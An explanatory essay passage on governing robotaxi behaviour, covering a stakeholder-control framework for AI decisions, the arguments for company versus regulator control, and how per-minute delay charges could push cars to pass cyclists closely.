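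In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring companies to get local communities' approval before deploying robotaxis. The plan excluded New York City but was still too controversial, and Hochul withdrew it in February, Vital City reports. A committee of the US House of Representatives has voted to advance a bill that would override much state regulation, which would move these decisions even further from local communities.

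### Could the people affected decide?

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose giving everyone affected by an AI system some control over it. Their proposal covers AI in general, but it fits cars well. They treat a system as a function that receives a situation X and the stated preferences P of n stakeholders, and returns an outcome Y:

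f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

A car choosing a manoeuvre could ignore the preferences of everyone around it, including a cyclist ahead, and still treat them all equally, so equal treatment alone is a weak standard. Bachmann and colleagues suggest testing whether people do at least as well when they state their preferences as when they don't. An auditor could run a car's planner on 1,000 recorded encounters with cyclists, once with the cyclists' stated preferences and once without. If stating them left the cyclists worse off in 100 encounters, the planner would score 90 per cent.

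They also want people to have a say at earlier stages, from deciding whether to build a system to choosing its training data and objectives. For example, stakeholders could agree before development starts on limits the finished system must meet. For numerical limits, such as a minimum gap, Bachmann and colleagues recommend rules based on the median, which is hard to shift by exaggerating. They would also check whether any group loses systematically over many decisions, such as the thousands of times a day that a fleet overtakes.

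The outcome depends on whose preferences count and how much weight each gets. Bachmann and colleagues define stakeholders as everyone affected, including the general public, but exclude the company that controls the system because it already has the final say. They leave other institutions to find overlooked groups. They accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others, and suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could set the weights. Someone still has to choose the council, and if most of its members drive and few cycle, the median gap will probably reflect what drivers consider enough room.

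Bachmann and colleagues have not tried their proposed framework on a real system. Most pedestrians also have neither the time nor the knowledge to judge a planner's settings. Bachmann and colleagues expect advocacy groups or regulators to speak for pedestrians in many cases, which makes collective control look more like ordinary regulation with better consultation.

### The case for firms and the case for regulators

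Companies have some good arguments for keeping these decisions. They have the driving data, they can correct a bad setting with a software update, and, as Ludwick said, road rules sometimes conflict. No legislature could specify in advance what a car should do behind every stopped truck. A company that frightens the public also risks losing its permission to operate. But competition rewards a company far more for pleasing its passengers than for being considerate to anyone else, because passengers who dislike how its cars drive can switch to a rival, while pedestrians can't choose which cars they share the street with.

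Harm to outsiders is a standard reason for regulation. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) want regulators to address harms such as pollution, congestion, road damage and loss of privacy. They also want regulators to require transparent fares and keep the market open to new companies, since a single dominant company could abuse its power. They argue that robotaxis may make some long-standing public goals politically achievable for the first time.

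Charging companies for harm can make them consider people they don't serve, but the charges have to cover the right harms. Suppose a city charges a robotaxi company 30 cents for every minute its car delays another vehicle. If the robotaxi waits behind a cyclist for two minutes with three cars behind it, the company owes $1.80. It can avoid the charge by having the robotaxi pass close to the cyclist, which costs the company nothing if nobody is hurt. The city would also have to charge for frightening the cyclist, or set a minimum passing distance and enforce it.
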